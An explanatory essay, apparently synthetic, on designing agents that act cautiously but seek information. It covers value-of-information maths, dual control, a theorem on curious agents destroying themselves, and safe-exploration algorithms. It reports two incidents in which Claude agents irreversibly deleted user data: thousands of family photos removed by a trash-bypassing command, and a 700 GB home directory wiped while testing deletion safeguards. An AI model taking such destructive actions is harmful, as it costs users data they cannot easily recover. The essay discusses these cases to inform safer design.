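# Cautious in action, curious in questioning: a design pattern for aligned agents

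## What does it mean to be cautious in action and curious in questioning?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as booking a flight, editing files or steering a robot. Often the agent is unsure what its actions will do or what the person wants. Researchers in several fields have designed agents that treat this uncertainty as a reason against taking an action but a reason for seeking information. This combination of conservative action and optimistic information-seeking is called "the split" here. A small numerical example shows how the split works and how much of it follows from ordinary decision theory.

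### A folder that may be junk

Someone tells an assistant to free disk space. The assistant finds a large folder and puts the probability that it is junk at 0.8. Deleting junk is worth +10. But there is a 0.2 probability that the folder holds the only copy of records the person needs, and deleting those is worth −100. The assistant can also leave the folder alone, which is worth 0, or ask first, which subtracts 1 for the person's time and attention. We assume for now that the person answers correctly.

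The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

| | Junk (0.8) | Needed records (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 | −12 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | +9 | −1 | 7 |

Let *p* be the probability that the folder is junk. Deleting has an expected value of 110*p* − 100 and asking has an expected value of 10*p* − 1, so asking is better than deleting until *p* reaches 0.99. Asking is also better than leaving the folder alone once *p* passes 0.1. At *p* = 0.95, the assistant is fairly confident that the folder is junk, and deleting has an expected value of 4.5, but asking has one of 8.5.

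Asking and deleting both yield the +10 when the folder is junk, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Asking always carries a penalty *c*, while deleting carries a loss *L* with probability 1 − *p*. Asking is therefore better until *p* reaches 1 − *c*/*L*, which here is 1 − 1/100, or 0.99.

This assistant is cautious and curious without being told to be. It maximises expected value, and a wrong action could lose far more than asking a question would. Being able to ask also makes it more cautious. It would delete once *p* passed 10/11, or about 0.91, if it couldn't ask, but it holds off until 0.99 because it can. A forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, makes the related point that being unsure of its utility function, the scale on which it values outcomes, does not by itself make an agent conservative. It matters whether the agent expects to learn anything.

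Dividing the range of probabilities into three zones is an old idea. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that estimated from an email the probability that its user would want to schedule a meeting. Horvitz plotted the expected utility of doing nothing, asking and acting against that probability. Each plot is a straight line, and their crossings give two thresholds, one between inaction and dialogue and one between dialogue and action. Microsoft's *Disambiguate before acting* gives designers similar guidance. It recommends asking when the system is unsure, considering not interrupting when its confidence is high, and considering suppressing the feature altogether when its confidence is extremely low.

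### What a question is worth

The value of information is the best value attainable after learning something, minus the best value attainable without learning it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, spell this out for agents built on language models. The agent has a belief *b*, a probability for each thing the user might want, and *V*(*b*) is the expected utility of the best act under that belief. A question *q* has possible answers *y*, and each would produce a new belief *b<sub>y</sub>*. The value of the question is then

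VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y* | *q*, *b*) · *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*).

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from the value of the information and asks only if the result is positive. For the folder, *V*(*b*) is 0, since the best uninformed act is to leave it alone. The average value after the answer is 8, so the information is worth 8. Subtracting the cost of 1 leaves 7, so the agent asks.

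As *p* rises, this value climbs to a peak of about 9.1 at *p* = 10/11, where deleting the folder and leaving it alone are equally good, and then falls. At *p* = 0.5, where the assistant is most uncertain about the folder, the answer is worth only 5. The agent should therefore ask when the answer could change a decision that matters, not simply when it is unsure. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) describes the limiting case, where an answer has no positive information value because it doesn't change the agent's belief, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. For example, the assistant gains nothing by asking who named the folder if that has no bearing on whether to delete it.

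The value of the information also equals the agent's expected regret, where regret is how much worse the agent does than a reference policy. Here the reference is an assistant that already knows what is in the folder. Leaving the folder alone has a regret of 10 if it is junk and 0 if it is not, so the expected regret is 8. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, built a model of human question-asking on this equality.

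They also ran experiments. In one, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to act or to ask in situations such as a friend's request for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Other situations had higher stakes, such as one where they might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. As the theory predicts, people rated asking higher when mistakes were more serious, though the difference was only about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some uncertainty, compared with none, raised the rating by about 20 points, but more uncertainty added practically nothing. The effect of uncertainty therefore looked more like a single step than the smooth curve in the folder example.

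### Uncertainty about the world and about the objective

The phrase "the only copy of records the person needs" contains two unknowns. One is whether other copies exist, which is a fact about the world, and the assistant can check for them by comparing the folder with the backups. The other is whether the person needs the records. That is a fact about the objective, meaning what the person wants, and the disk may hold no evidence of it.

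*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an airline's assistant for a "later" flight. Only the traveller can explain what "later" means. The ticket number and the available flights are in the airline's system, so asking the traveller for them wastes time. To tell these cases apart, the paper's method generates several interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the agent's next action under each. If the interpretations point to different actions, the agent asks the user. If they agree but the right action is still unclear, the agent checks its environment, such as the airline's system.

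In 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes retail and airline customer service, Li and colleagues classed 89.1% of the cases of doubt as concerning the world and 10.9% as concerning the user. Customer service has large databases and fairly standard requests, so the proportions could be quite different for an agent that plans a wedding. Still, an agent that questions its user whenever it is in doubt will often ask the wrong party.

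### Acts that nobody can take back

The −100 in the example stands for an irreversible act, whose harm later good behaviour cannot repair. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call such errors catastrophes and point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Because most learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, they measure the agent's regret against a mentor, a trusted supervisor who can show the agent what to do, with agent and mentor starting from the same state. An agent that does irreversible damage and then acts as well as it still can therefore counts as having failed.

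Reversibility changes the answer for the folder. Suppose that deleted files go to a trash folder and that restoring them carries a penalty of 2 instead of 100. Deleting is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 and asking is still worth 7, so the assistant should go ahead and let the person object. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) count what the agent would learn from a correction as part of the value of acting. When mistakes are easy to correct, their agent often finds that a question adds nothing.

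In a similar real case from 2026, NDTV reported that a venture capitalist let Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent organise his wife's desktop and delete "temporary office files". The agent removed a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs, using a terminal command that bypassed the Trash. Standard recovery tools failed, but the family got the pictures back with help from Apple Support and iCloud, Apple's online storage. The harm depended on which command the agent chose and whether a backup existed, and an agent can check both before it deletes anything.

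### Pessimism and optimism

A real assistant has to estimate the 0.8 figure itself, and its estimate may be badly off. Several hypotheses about the folder, each with different probabilities, may fit the evidence. Pessimism means judging an act by the worst outcome among the hypotheses it still considers plausible. Optimism means choosing what to investigate as if the best plausible hypothesis might be true.

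Both terms are standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Exploration is trial and error done more to learn than to gain immediate reward. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, the usual strategy for an agent that can collect new data is optimism: it raises its value estimates where it is uncertain, which draws it towards places it knows little about. When an agent must learn from a fixed set of old data, it cannot check uncertain estimates by collecting more, so pessimistic algorithms lower them instead. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) report in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that when an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, pessimism suits a short deployment and optimism a long one, because the gains from early exploration take time to outweigh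 the reward given up.

An agent with the split uses caution and curiosity for different purposes, whereas those works treat them as competing or successive approaches to the same task. The algorithm in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looks for the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward, but only among policies whose pessimistic estimate of cost stays under a limit. *ActSafe* (2024) goes further by using disagreement among its models of the environment both as a mark against a policy's safety and as a reward for exploring.

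### Probes and queries

An agent can learn through probes or queries. A probe is an action on the world that the agent takes at least partly to learn from the result, while a query is a request to a person for information. For example, an assistant could probe by renaming a folder to see whether any program breaks, or query by asking the folder's owner.

The difference matters because an action has the same side effects even when its purpose is to learn something. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, asked Anthropic's Claude for a script to clear up the temporary files that other agents left behind. Because the script would delete data permanently, Claude tested whether it was safe. The test itself destroyed 700 GB, including Guillemot's data folder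 and a week of work.

Other probes are nearly harmless. Listing a folder's contents changes nothing of consequence, and Li and colleagues restrict their agent's checks to read-only tools for this reason. A cautious agent therefore has to judge each probe, like any other action, by its possible effects.

ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), lets an agent learn about unsafe states without entering them, by generating hypothetical behaviour and asking people to evaluate it. A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), trained an agent in a simulated 3D world with about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour that reinforcement learning typically involves. This required people to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states when they saw them.

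A query mainly takes up a person's attention, and the amount varies. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, distinguish the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay while the task waits. Their agents can search old records instead of asking, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer is in the records, and that one search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with probability 0.25, a second after one failure with about 0.17, and a third after two failures with 0.10. When several agents share one person, the best moment to ask also depends on what the other agents need. Wang and colleagues prove that no ranking of the waiting questions is optimal if it looks at each agent separately. The folder example sets the burden of a query at 1, but that burden rises with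 the queue.

Frequent questions can also make the answers less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from the company's coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, but Anthropic also takes the figure as a sign that review can become habitual. Habitual approval would make asking about the folder less valuable. If the person approves a fraction *r* of the deletions that would destroy needed records, asking is worth 7 − 20*r*. At *r* = 0.35, asking is worth no more than leaving the folder alone.

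### A shared structure and three open questions

The split between cautious action and curious questioning is common to several literatures, and no single theory or algorithm defines it. It appears in Horvitz's work on interface design, in safe exploration algorithms such as ActSafe, and in work on mentors. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst among its plausible models of the world and, because pessimism discourages exploration, can hand a decision to a mentor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues start from assistance games, cooperative games in which a machine serves a human objective that only the human knows. Assumptions differ greatly across these fields, so a proof about an exploring robot with a known safety limit guarantees nothing about an assistant that reads email.

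To be worth adopting, the pattern must first be coherent. The assistant in the folder example followed one rule throughout, but an agent that is pessimistic about actions and optimistic about information treats the same uncertainty in two different ways. Some principle has to justify the difference, because a strict pessimist would expect the worst from a question too and would refuse to ask it.

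Curiosity also has risks. An agent that highly values information has a reason to run probes like the one that emptied Guillemot's disk, and even a query can do harm if it exposes a secret or steers the person who answers.

It is also hard to verify why an assistant asks. Two trained assistants may both ask about the folder, one because it weighs the possible loss against the interruption, the other because its training rewarded the habit of asking. They behave identically until a case comes up that the habit does not cover.

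## Why does neither caution nor curiosity work alone?

The assistant in the folder example could ask a person. But many machines have nobody to ask and can learn about the world only by acting on it. Control engineers have studied this situation since 1960. A controller is a device or program that sets an input, such as a heater's power, to bring an output, such as a room's temperature, to a target. If nobody has measured how strongly the heater warms the room, the controller has to switch it on to find out.

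In *Dual control theory. I*, Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control, in which a controller directs an unknown system while investigating it. *Robust Dual Control based on Gain Scheduling* (Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues, 2020) describes each input as having both a "directing" effect and a "probing" effect. *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) credits Feldbaum with showing that an optimal decision may give up some performance now for information that improves later decisions.

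Engineers call the two ways uncertainty influences control "caution" and "probing". Jacobs and Patchell (1972) concluded in *Caution and probing in stochastic control* that some control laws need a term for each, and Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976) worked out a formula for both in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*. Their caution term covers uncertainty that the present input cannot reduce but can make more harmful. Their probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when later decisions are made, which the present input can reduce. The two terms often conflict. In Bar-Shalom's *Stochastic dynamic programming* (1981), caution makes control less aggressive and probing makes it more aggressive.

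### How caution stops learning

Take a system with one input *u* and one output *y*:

*y* = *b*·*u* + *e*

Here *b* is the gain, the unknown strength of the input's effect, and *e* is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The controller has a target *r* for the output and an estimate *b̂* of the gain. In this section, *p* is the variance of that estimate, a measure of uncertainty, rather than a probability as before.

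The simplest controller treats its estimate as exact and sets *u* = *r*/*b̂*. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. A cautious controller instead minimises the expected squared error, which is

E[(*y* − *r*)²] = (*b̂u* − *r*)² + *pu*² + 1.

The first part is the error that would remain if the estimate were right. The second comes from the uncertain gain, and it grows with the square of the input. The 1 is noise, which no input can remove. Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives 2*b̂*(*b̂u* − *r*) + 2*pu* = 0, and so

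*u* = *b̂r*/(*b̂*² + *p*).

With *b̂* = *r* = 1, certainty equivalence always chooses an input of 1. The cautious input falls as the variance rises:

| Variance *p* | Cautious input | Expected squared error: cautious input | Expected squared error: input of 1 | Variance after the cautious input | Variance after an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
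| 9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10 | 8.26 | 0.9 |

Caution is clearly right about the next trial. At *p* = 9 it avoids an expected error of 10. But doing nothing has an expected error of 2, so the cautious controller has almost stopped controlling, and it has almost stopped learning too. The last two columns follow from the variance update rule, which for this system is 1/*p*′ = 1/*p* + *u*², where *p*′ is the variance after the trial. Learning depends on the square of the input, so an input a tenth as large adds a hundredth as much to 1/*p*.

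The controller learns little from small inputs, so the uncertainty persists and keeps the inputs small. This is the turn-off phenomenon, the subject of Wittenmark's *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). If *b* is constant, the variance still falls, but very slowly. If *b* drifts, as it does when equipment wears, the variance can rise. Suppose the drift adds 1 to the variance after every trial, and hold *b̂* at 1 for simplicity. The cautious input always reduces the variance by less than 1, so the variance grows without limit, from 9 to 9.26, 9.51, 9.75 and so on, while the input shrinks towards zero. A constant input of 1 would bring the variance down to about 1.6 and keep it there. Ritschel (2026), in the lecture series *Stochastic Adaptive Control*, therefore recommends cautious controllers only for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant.

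The cautious formula never probes because it chooses each input as if no trials followed. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is optimal only for the last trial of a sequence, when no later decision could use the information. When more trials follow, a larger input can lower the total expected error. At *p* = 9, raising the input from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.6 to the expected error of the current trial and takes about 0.35 off that of the next. Even if the controller then learned nothing more, the reductions would exceed the added error within five further trials.

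How much a cautious controller loses by ignoring future learning varies a lot. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated seven versions of a system controlled over two periods, with 10,000 runs for each input they compared. In six versions, a cautious controller that ignored future learning came within 5% of the lowest cost they could find. In the seventh, the estimated gain was zero, so the controller had no indication of which direction of input would help. The cautious formula gives *u* = 0 when the estimated gain is zero, whatever the variance. Four of the controllers applied no input, at an average cost of 24.1. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own controller, which had a probing term, applied 2.4 and reduced the cost to 18.7. The best input they found, 1.67, reduced it to 17.6. Two periods leave little time to use what is learned, so the six good results probably overstate how well caution works.

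A pessimistic agent can still explore if it plans further ahead. The controller in Rantzer's *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) plans against the worst gain in a bounded set, and it randomises its input to learn when its data are insufficient. In one simulation of an unstable system, whose state grows if left alone, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomised its input for one step and quickly learned the gain. Rantzer's proof also covers systems stable enough to need no control, where a permanent input of zero meets the guarantee. Worst-case planning therefore seems to stop an agent from learning mainly when doing nothing looks acceptable.

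Preparing for the worst can also hurt performance where the worst is rare. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a gambling task in which the world is either safe or risky. The cautious agent doesn't estimate how likely each kind of world is and guards against both. When only 1% of worlds were risky, it had substantially higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents, which assign a probability to every hypothesis and update it on the evidence.

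### Adding curiosity to a cautious controller

In principle, the controller can solve the problem exactly by treating its own belief, here *b̂* and *p*, as part of the system's state and planning how each input will change that belief. Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, develop a theory of this kind for the equation above with several unknown gains, but only after replacing the noise with a simpler kind. Klenske and Hennig report that optimal dual control is practically unsolvable in most cases. Even their two-step example with a single unknown gain involves averages with no closed formula.

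Engineers therefore use approximations, many of which, according to *Adaptive dual control* (2002), start from a cautious controller and add some probing. Ritschel lists several ways to add probing, including a minimum input size, an extra test signal, and a bonus for reducing uncertainty.

The bonus shows how delicate the balance is. Suppose the controller subtracts λ·*p*/*p*′ from its expected error, so that it scores better the more the variance shrinks. The best input becomes

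*u* = *b̂r*/(*b̂*² + (1 − λ)*p*).

At λ = 0 this is the cautious controller. At λ = 1 the uncertainty drops out, and the controller again treats its estimate as exact. With *b̂* = 1 and *p* = 9, the denominator reaches zero at λ = 10/9, a bonus only about 11% above the value that cancels caution. Beyond that point the score improves without limit as the input grows, so the controller would apply the largest input the equipment allows.

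### How curiosity ends in destruction

A badly tuned bonus is an engineering mistake that a better design might fix. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that no design lets an agent with a very ambitious guarantee explore everything it needs to and stay safe.

In this setting, an agent chooses an action, receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and continues forever without a reset. The environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. The setting drops the usual assumption that mistakes are recoverable, formally called ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from every state to every other state.

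The value of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, is the expected future reward from the present moment, with later rewards counting for less, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment ν,

*V*\*<sub>ν</sub>(*h*) − *V*<sup>π</sup><sub>ν</sub>(*h*) → 0 with probability 1

as its history *h* grows. *V*\* is the value that the best policy could attain from that same history.

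Because of the last condition, an agent that falls into a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal from then on, since no agent could do better from inside the trap. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as one reason researchers usually assume ergodicity. Plaut and colleagues use regret against a mentor, which would count the fall against the agent.

Agents that meet the standard exist, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents the first one, called Inq. The more Inq expects exploring to change its beliefs, the more likely it is to explore. This is a purer form of curiosity than the value of information in the folder example, because Inq may investigate something with no foreseeable bearing on its reward.

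According to the 2020 theorem, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true environment satisfies an assumption called "No Heaven", then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, there is no recognisable, recurring situation in which a fixed plan would have at least some fixed chance of causing it.

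Suppose the event is the agent's own destruction. Then the agent either is destroyed or reaches a point where it can no longer destroy itself by any such plan. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great many ordinary abilities to reach it. The event could also be the deletion of someone's only copy of their records.

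### The assumption and the proof

The No Heaven assumption excludes environments in which the agent's value approaches 1, meaning nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent in one would have nothing better to look for and could safely stop exploring. The assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often.

The core of the proof is the "try everything" lemma, which covers any plan that a program could carry out, any number of steps *m*, and any situation that a program could recognise and that recurs infinitely often. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows that plan for *m* steps from that situation infinitely many times.

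The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some plan seven times and never again. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent completes the plan an eighth time, then gives the maximum reward forever. A program could compute this environment too, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. But the agent never makes an eighth attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way in both.

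In the second environment, the eighth attempt would have a value of 1. The No Heaven assumption keeps the agent's actual value below 1, so the gap between the two values never shrinks to zero. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. For plans of several steps, Cohen and colleagues use induction to show that the agent infinitely often comes within one step of completing the plan.

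The theorem follows because, if destruction stays accessible, some plan leads to it with probability at least ε on each attempt, and the agent keeps attempting that plan forever. The chance of surviving *k* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>, which goes to zero as *k* grows. With ε = 0.001, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand.

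One of the three met this problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing something enormous. He would have had to jump to be certain of eventually doing as well as possible in every conceivable world.

### Agents with weaker goals

The theorem applies only to agents with a guarantee that covers every computable world, and few designers need one that broad. The second environment in the proof is absurd, and if designers can rule it out in advance, their agent has no reason to make the eighth attempt. Methods that keep a robot within a safe set, the states certified safe under every plausible hypothesis, also depend on ruling out some environments in advance. Designers can also accept a weaker guarantee. Mentee, which Cohen and colleagues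 present in the same paper, leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite time, so an assistant that runs for a week may never try a fatal experiment. A related theorem, for agents that become optimal only on average, has the weaker conclusion that the event happens or stops being accessible at a steady frequency.

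The result is substantial even with these limits. Researchers already knew that agents designed to keep regret low in ergodic worlds fall into traps in worlds that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, because past mistakes don't count against the agent, but it is still enough to doom the agent.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem does not apply to an agent that weighs the expected benefit of each experiment, because such an agent may decide to stop experimenting. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is one example. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the point with a much simpler agent.

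The agent has two actions. The safe one always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step *i* and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to getting 0 forever and 1/(2(*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)) to each step *i* = 0, 1, 2, …, which is 1/4 for step 0. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

At step 0, always playing safe has a value of 0.5. Trying the other action once has a 1/4 chance of revealing a permanent reward of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action, which leaves it with 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The value of trying is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore.

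Now suppose the agent tries the other action at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "forever" rises to 102/103. A further attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. By the same calculation, it would stop trying after a failure as early as step 9.

This agent avoided the cautious controller's mistake by counting the whole future benefit of learning, which it found too small. Still, if the other action began to give reward at step 101, the agent will collect half of the available reward for the rest of its life and never find out. The agent estimates a 1 in 103 chance that it is missing some such opportunity, which seems a reasonable risk to accept for not testing everything.

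Reasonable behavior can still be unsafe, however. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) observe in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. If the agent in the example started out nearly certain that a deadly action was harmless and informative, the same arithmetic would lead it to try the action.

### One channel for acting and learning

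The cautious controller and the asymptotically optimal agent both go wrong because they can learn only by acting, though they go wrong in opposite ways. The controller cannot measure *b* without applying an input, and an input small enough to be harmless reveals almost nothing. Good control needs small signals while good estimation needs large ones, which Ritschel calls the "fundamental paradox of adaptive control". Similarly, the agent cannot find out what a dangerous plan does without carrying it out.

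Controlling a system well does not always supply the missing information either. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) considers a standard problem in which a controller balances errors against effort. In this problem, even a nearly optimal controller does not generate enough information to identify the system and find the optimal controller.

An agent with a second channel for information, such as a datasheet, can be as cautious as it likes with its inputs and still learn, which is the practical case for separating questions from actions. At *p* = 9 the cautious controller expects a squared error of 1.9, while a controller that knew *b* would expect only the 1 that comes from noise. Reading the value of *b* from a datasheet would therefore reduce the expected error by 0.9 on a single trial, without any input. Applying an input of 1 would also give information about *b*, but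 it would add 8.1 to the expected error of that trial.

But the second channel helps only if it contains the answer. For example, someone must have measured the gain given in the datasheet, and someone must know whether the folder matters. When no person or record can supply the missing fact, the agent can learn it only through a probe, and it needs some way to tell which probes are safe enough to run.

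## How can an agent explore while staying within what it knows to be safe?

An agent can tell whether a setting it has never tried is safe if it knows how quickly the outcome can change as the setting changes. Suppose a machine tunes the strength *x* of a nerve stimulator and reads a comfort score from the patient, with scores below 0 counted as unsafe. At *x* = 0 the score is 1. If each extra unit of strength changes the score by at most 0.5, the score cannot fall below 0 until *x* exceeds 2. The machine can therefore try any strength up to 2, even if nobody has tested any strength above 0.

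In 2015, Sui and colleagues built an algorithm called SafeOpt on this reasoning. SafeOpt and its successors limit the agent to actions that are safe even under pessimistic estimates, then use optimistic estimates of what it might find to choose among them. Most of these algorithms come from robotics and control engineering, where one bad test can wreck the machine.

### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

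SafeOpt keeps a lower and an upper bound on the score at every setting. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out its cycle, which has four steps:

1. Certify every setting *x*′ for which some certified setting *x* satisfies lower(*x*) − *L*·|*x* − *x*′| ≥ *h*. Here *L* is the largest possible change per unit (0.5 in the example) and *h* is the safety threshold (0).
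2. Among the certified settings, find the expanders, where a score as high as the upper bound would certify something new.
3. Find the potential maximisers, the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. Any of these could still be the best setting.
4. Measure the expander or potential maximiser with the widest gap between its bounds, then update the bounds.

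Step 1 is the pessimistic part because it uses lower bounds. Steps 2 and 3 use upper bounds, but only to choose among settings the agent has already certified.

For the stimulator, the bounds on the score at *x* are 1 − 0.5*x* and 1 + 0.5*x*. The gap between them is widest at the edge of the safe set, *x* = 2, so the machine measures there. If it reads 0.6, the score can't reach 0 for at least another 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 units, so the safe limit moves to 3.2. The reading also shows that the best setting isn't between 1.2 and 2.8, because scores there must be below the 1 already found at *x* = 0.

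If the true score is 1 − 0.2*x*, which reaches 0 at *x* = 5, the machine proceeds like this:

| Setting measured | Score | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.2 | 0.36 | 3.92 |
| 3.92 | 0.216 | 4.35 |

SafeOpt next measures a setting between 0.6 and 1.2, because settings there might still beat *x* = 0 and the gap between their bounds is 0.6, compared with only 0.43 at the edge, 4.35. Each later measurement at the edge moves it 40% of the remaining distance to 5. The edge can get arbitrarily close to 5 but never reach it, so guarantees for these methods include a small tolerance.

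Real readings are noisy. If the 0.6 could be off by 0.1, the machine has to use 0.5, and the limit moves only to 3. SafeOpt gets its bounds from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns noisy readings into an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. The bounds are the estimate plus or minus β times the uncertainty, so safety depends heavily on choosing β well.

### How much of the safe set is worth exploring

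SafeOpt chooses its expanders without regard to reward, so, as *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out, it pushes the boundary of the safe set outwards in every direction, including those already known to be poor. The paper's own method expands only towards regions that could contain the best setting.

A different approach is to finish expanding the region known to be safe before looking for reward. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) does this for problems where safety and reward are separate quantities that cannot sensibly be compared. In a test on synthetic data, a more conventional method missed the best setting because it had to explore so carefully to be equally safe. But a separate expansion stage can be wasteful, since the agent gets little reward while it explores regions it may never use.

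Sometimes designers can tolerate a small loss, which makes exploration easier. In Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall (2025), *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, each action's expected reward must be at least a fixed fraction of a known baseline action's at every round. Until the agents have enough data, they mix a little random exploration into the baseline action. After that, they consider only actions that meet the condition under every plausible parameter value, and take the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

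Suppose the baseline's expected reward is 0.5, the agents may lose at most 10% of it, and a random action's reward could be as low as −1. With a share ρ of random action, the worst expected reward is 0.5(1 − ρ) − ρ, which stays at or above 0.45 as long as ρ is at most 1/30. So the agents can make their actions about 3% random and stay within the 10% limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the safety condition adds only a lower-order term to the regret, so over a long run it accounts for relatively little of the total.

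### Getting there and back

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can measure any certified setting directly. But a planetary rover has to drive to a place before it can examine it, and it must not drive into a crater that it cannot leave. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) add a map cell to the safe set only if its lower bound is high enough, the rover can reach it from the existing safe set, and the rover can return there through certified cells. The return condition excludes the kind of trap that doomed the agent in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

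The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, also keeps an optimistic set of cells that might be safe. It sends the agent to a certified cell one step from these uncertain cells, choosing the one with the widest gap between its bounds. Once little uncertainty remains inside the safe set, the agent stops expanding that set and pursues reward.

CoLSAFE-MDP replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. Each new reading changes only the cells around it, so an update takes the same time no matter how much data the rover has collected. The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, which is a serious problem for a rover with a small computer.

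Murali and colleagues tested the method on elevation data from Mars, counting slopes steeper than 29° as unsafe. Its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing and entered no unsafe cells. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one. They also report 1,979 certified safe states, against 674 for the earlier method. That comparison is hard to interpret, because they describe the map as a 40 × 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe.

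Averaging in readings from neighbouring cells introduces an error that more data cannot remove, so the rover must expand its safe set more cautiously and needs more steps. With the settings used in the experiments, this error is 0.08, and the guarantee on the final policy allows a shortfall of more than 0.16 in reward per step.

### Planning when the agent does not know how it moves

CoLSAFE-MDP assumes that the rover knows where each action leads. So does *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), which sends an agent to informative places near the boundary of its safe set. A drone in gusty air doesn't know exactly where its actions lead, so it may plan to fly to an informative place and end up somewhere else.

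Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, solve this problem by certifying whole policies as safe, instead of places. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models of how the system responds to its inputs. A policy is safe under a model if it keeps the system within its limits at every step, whatever the noise, and ends in a region where the agent already knows how to stay safe.

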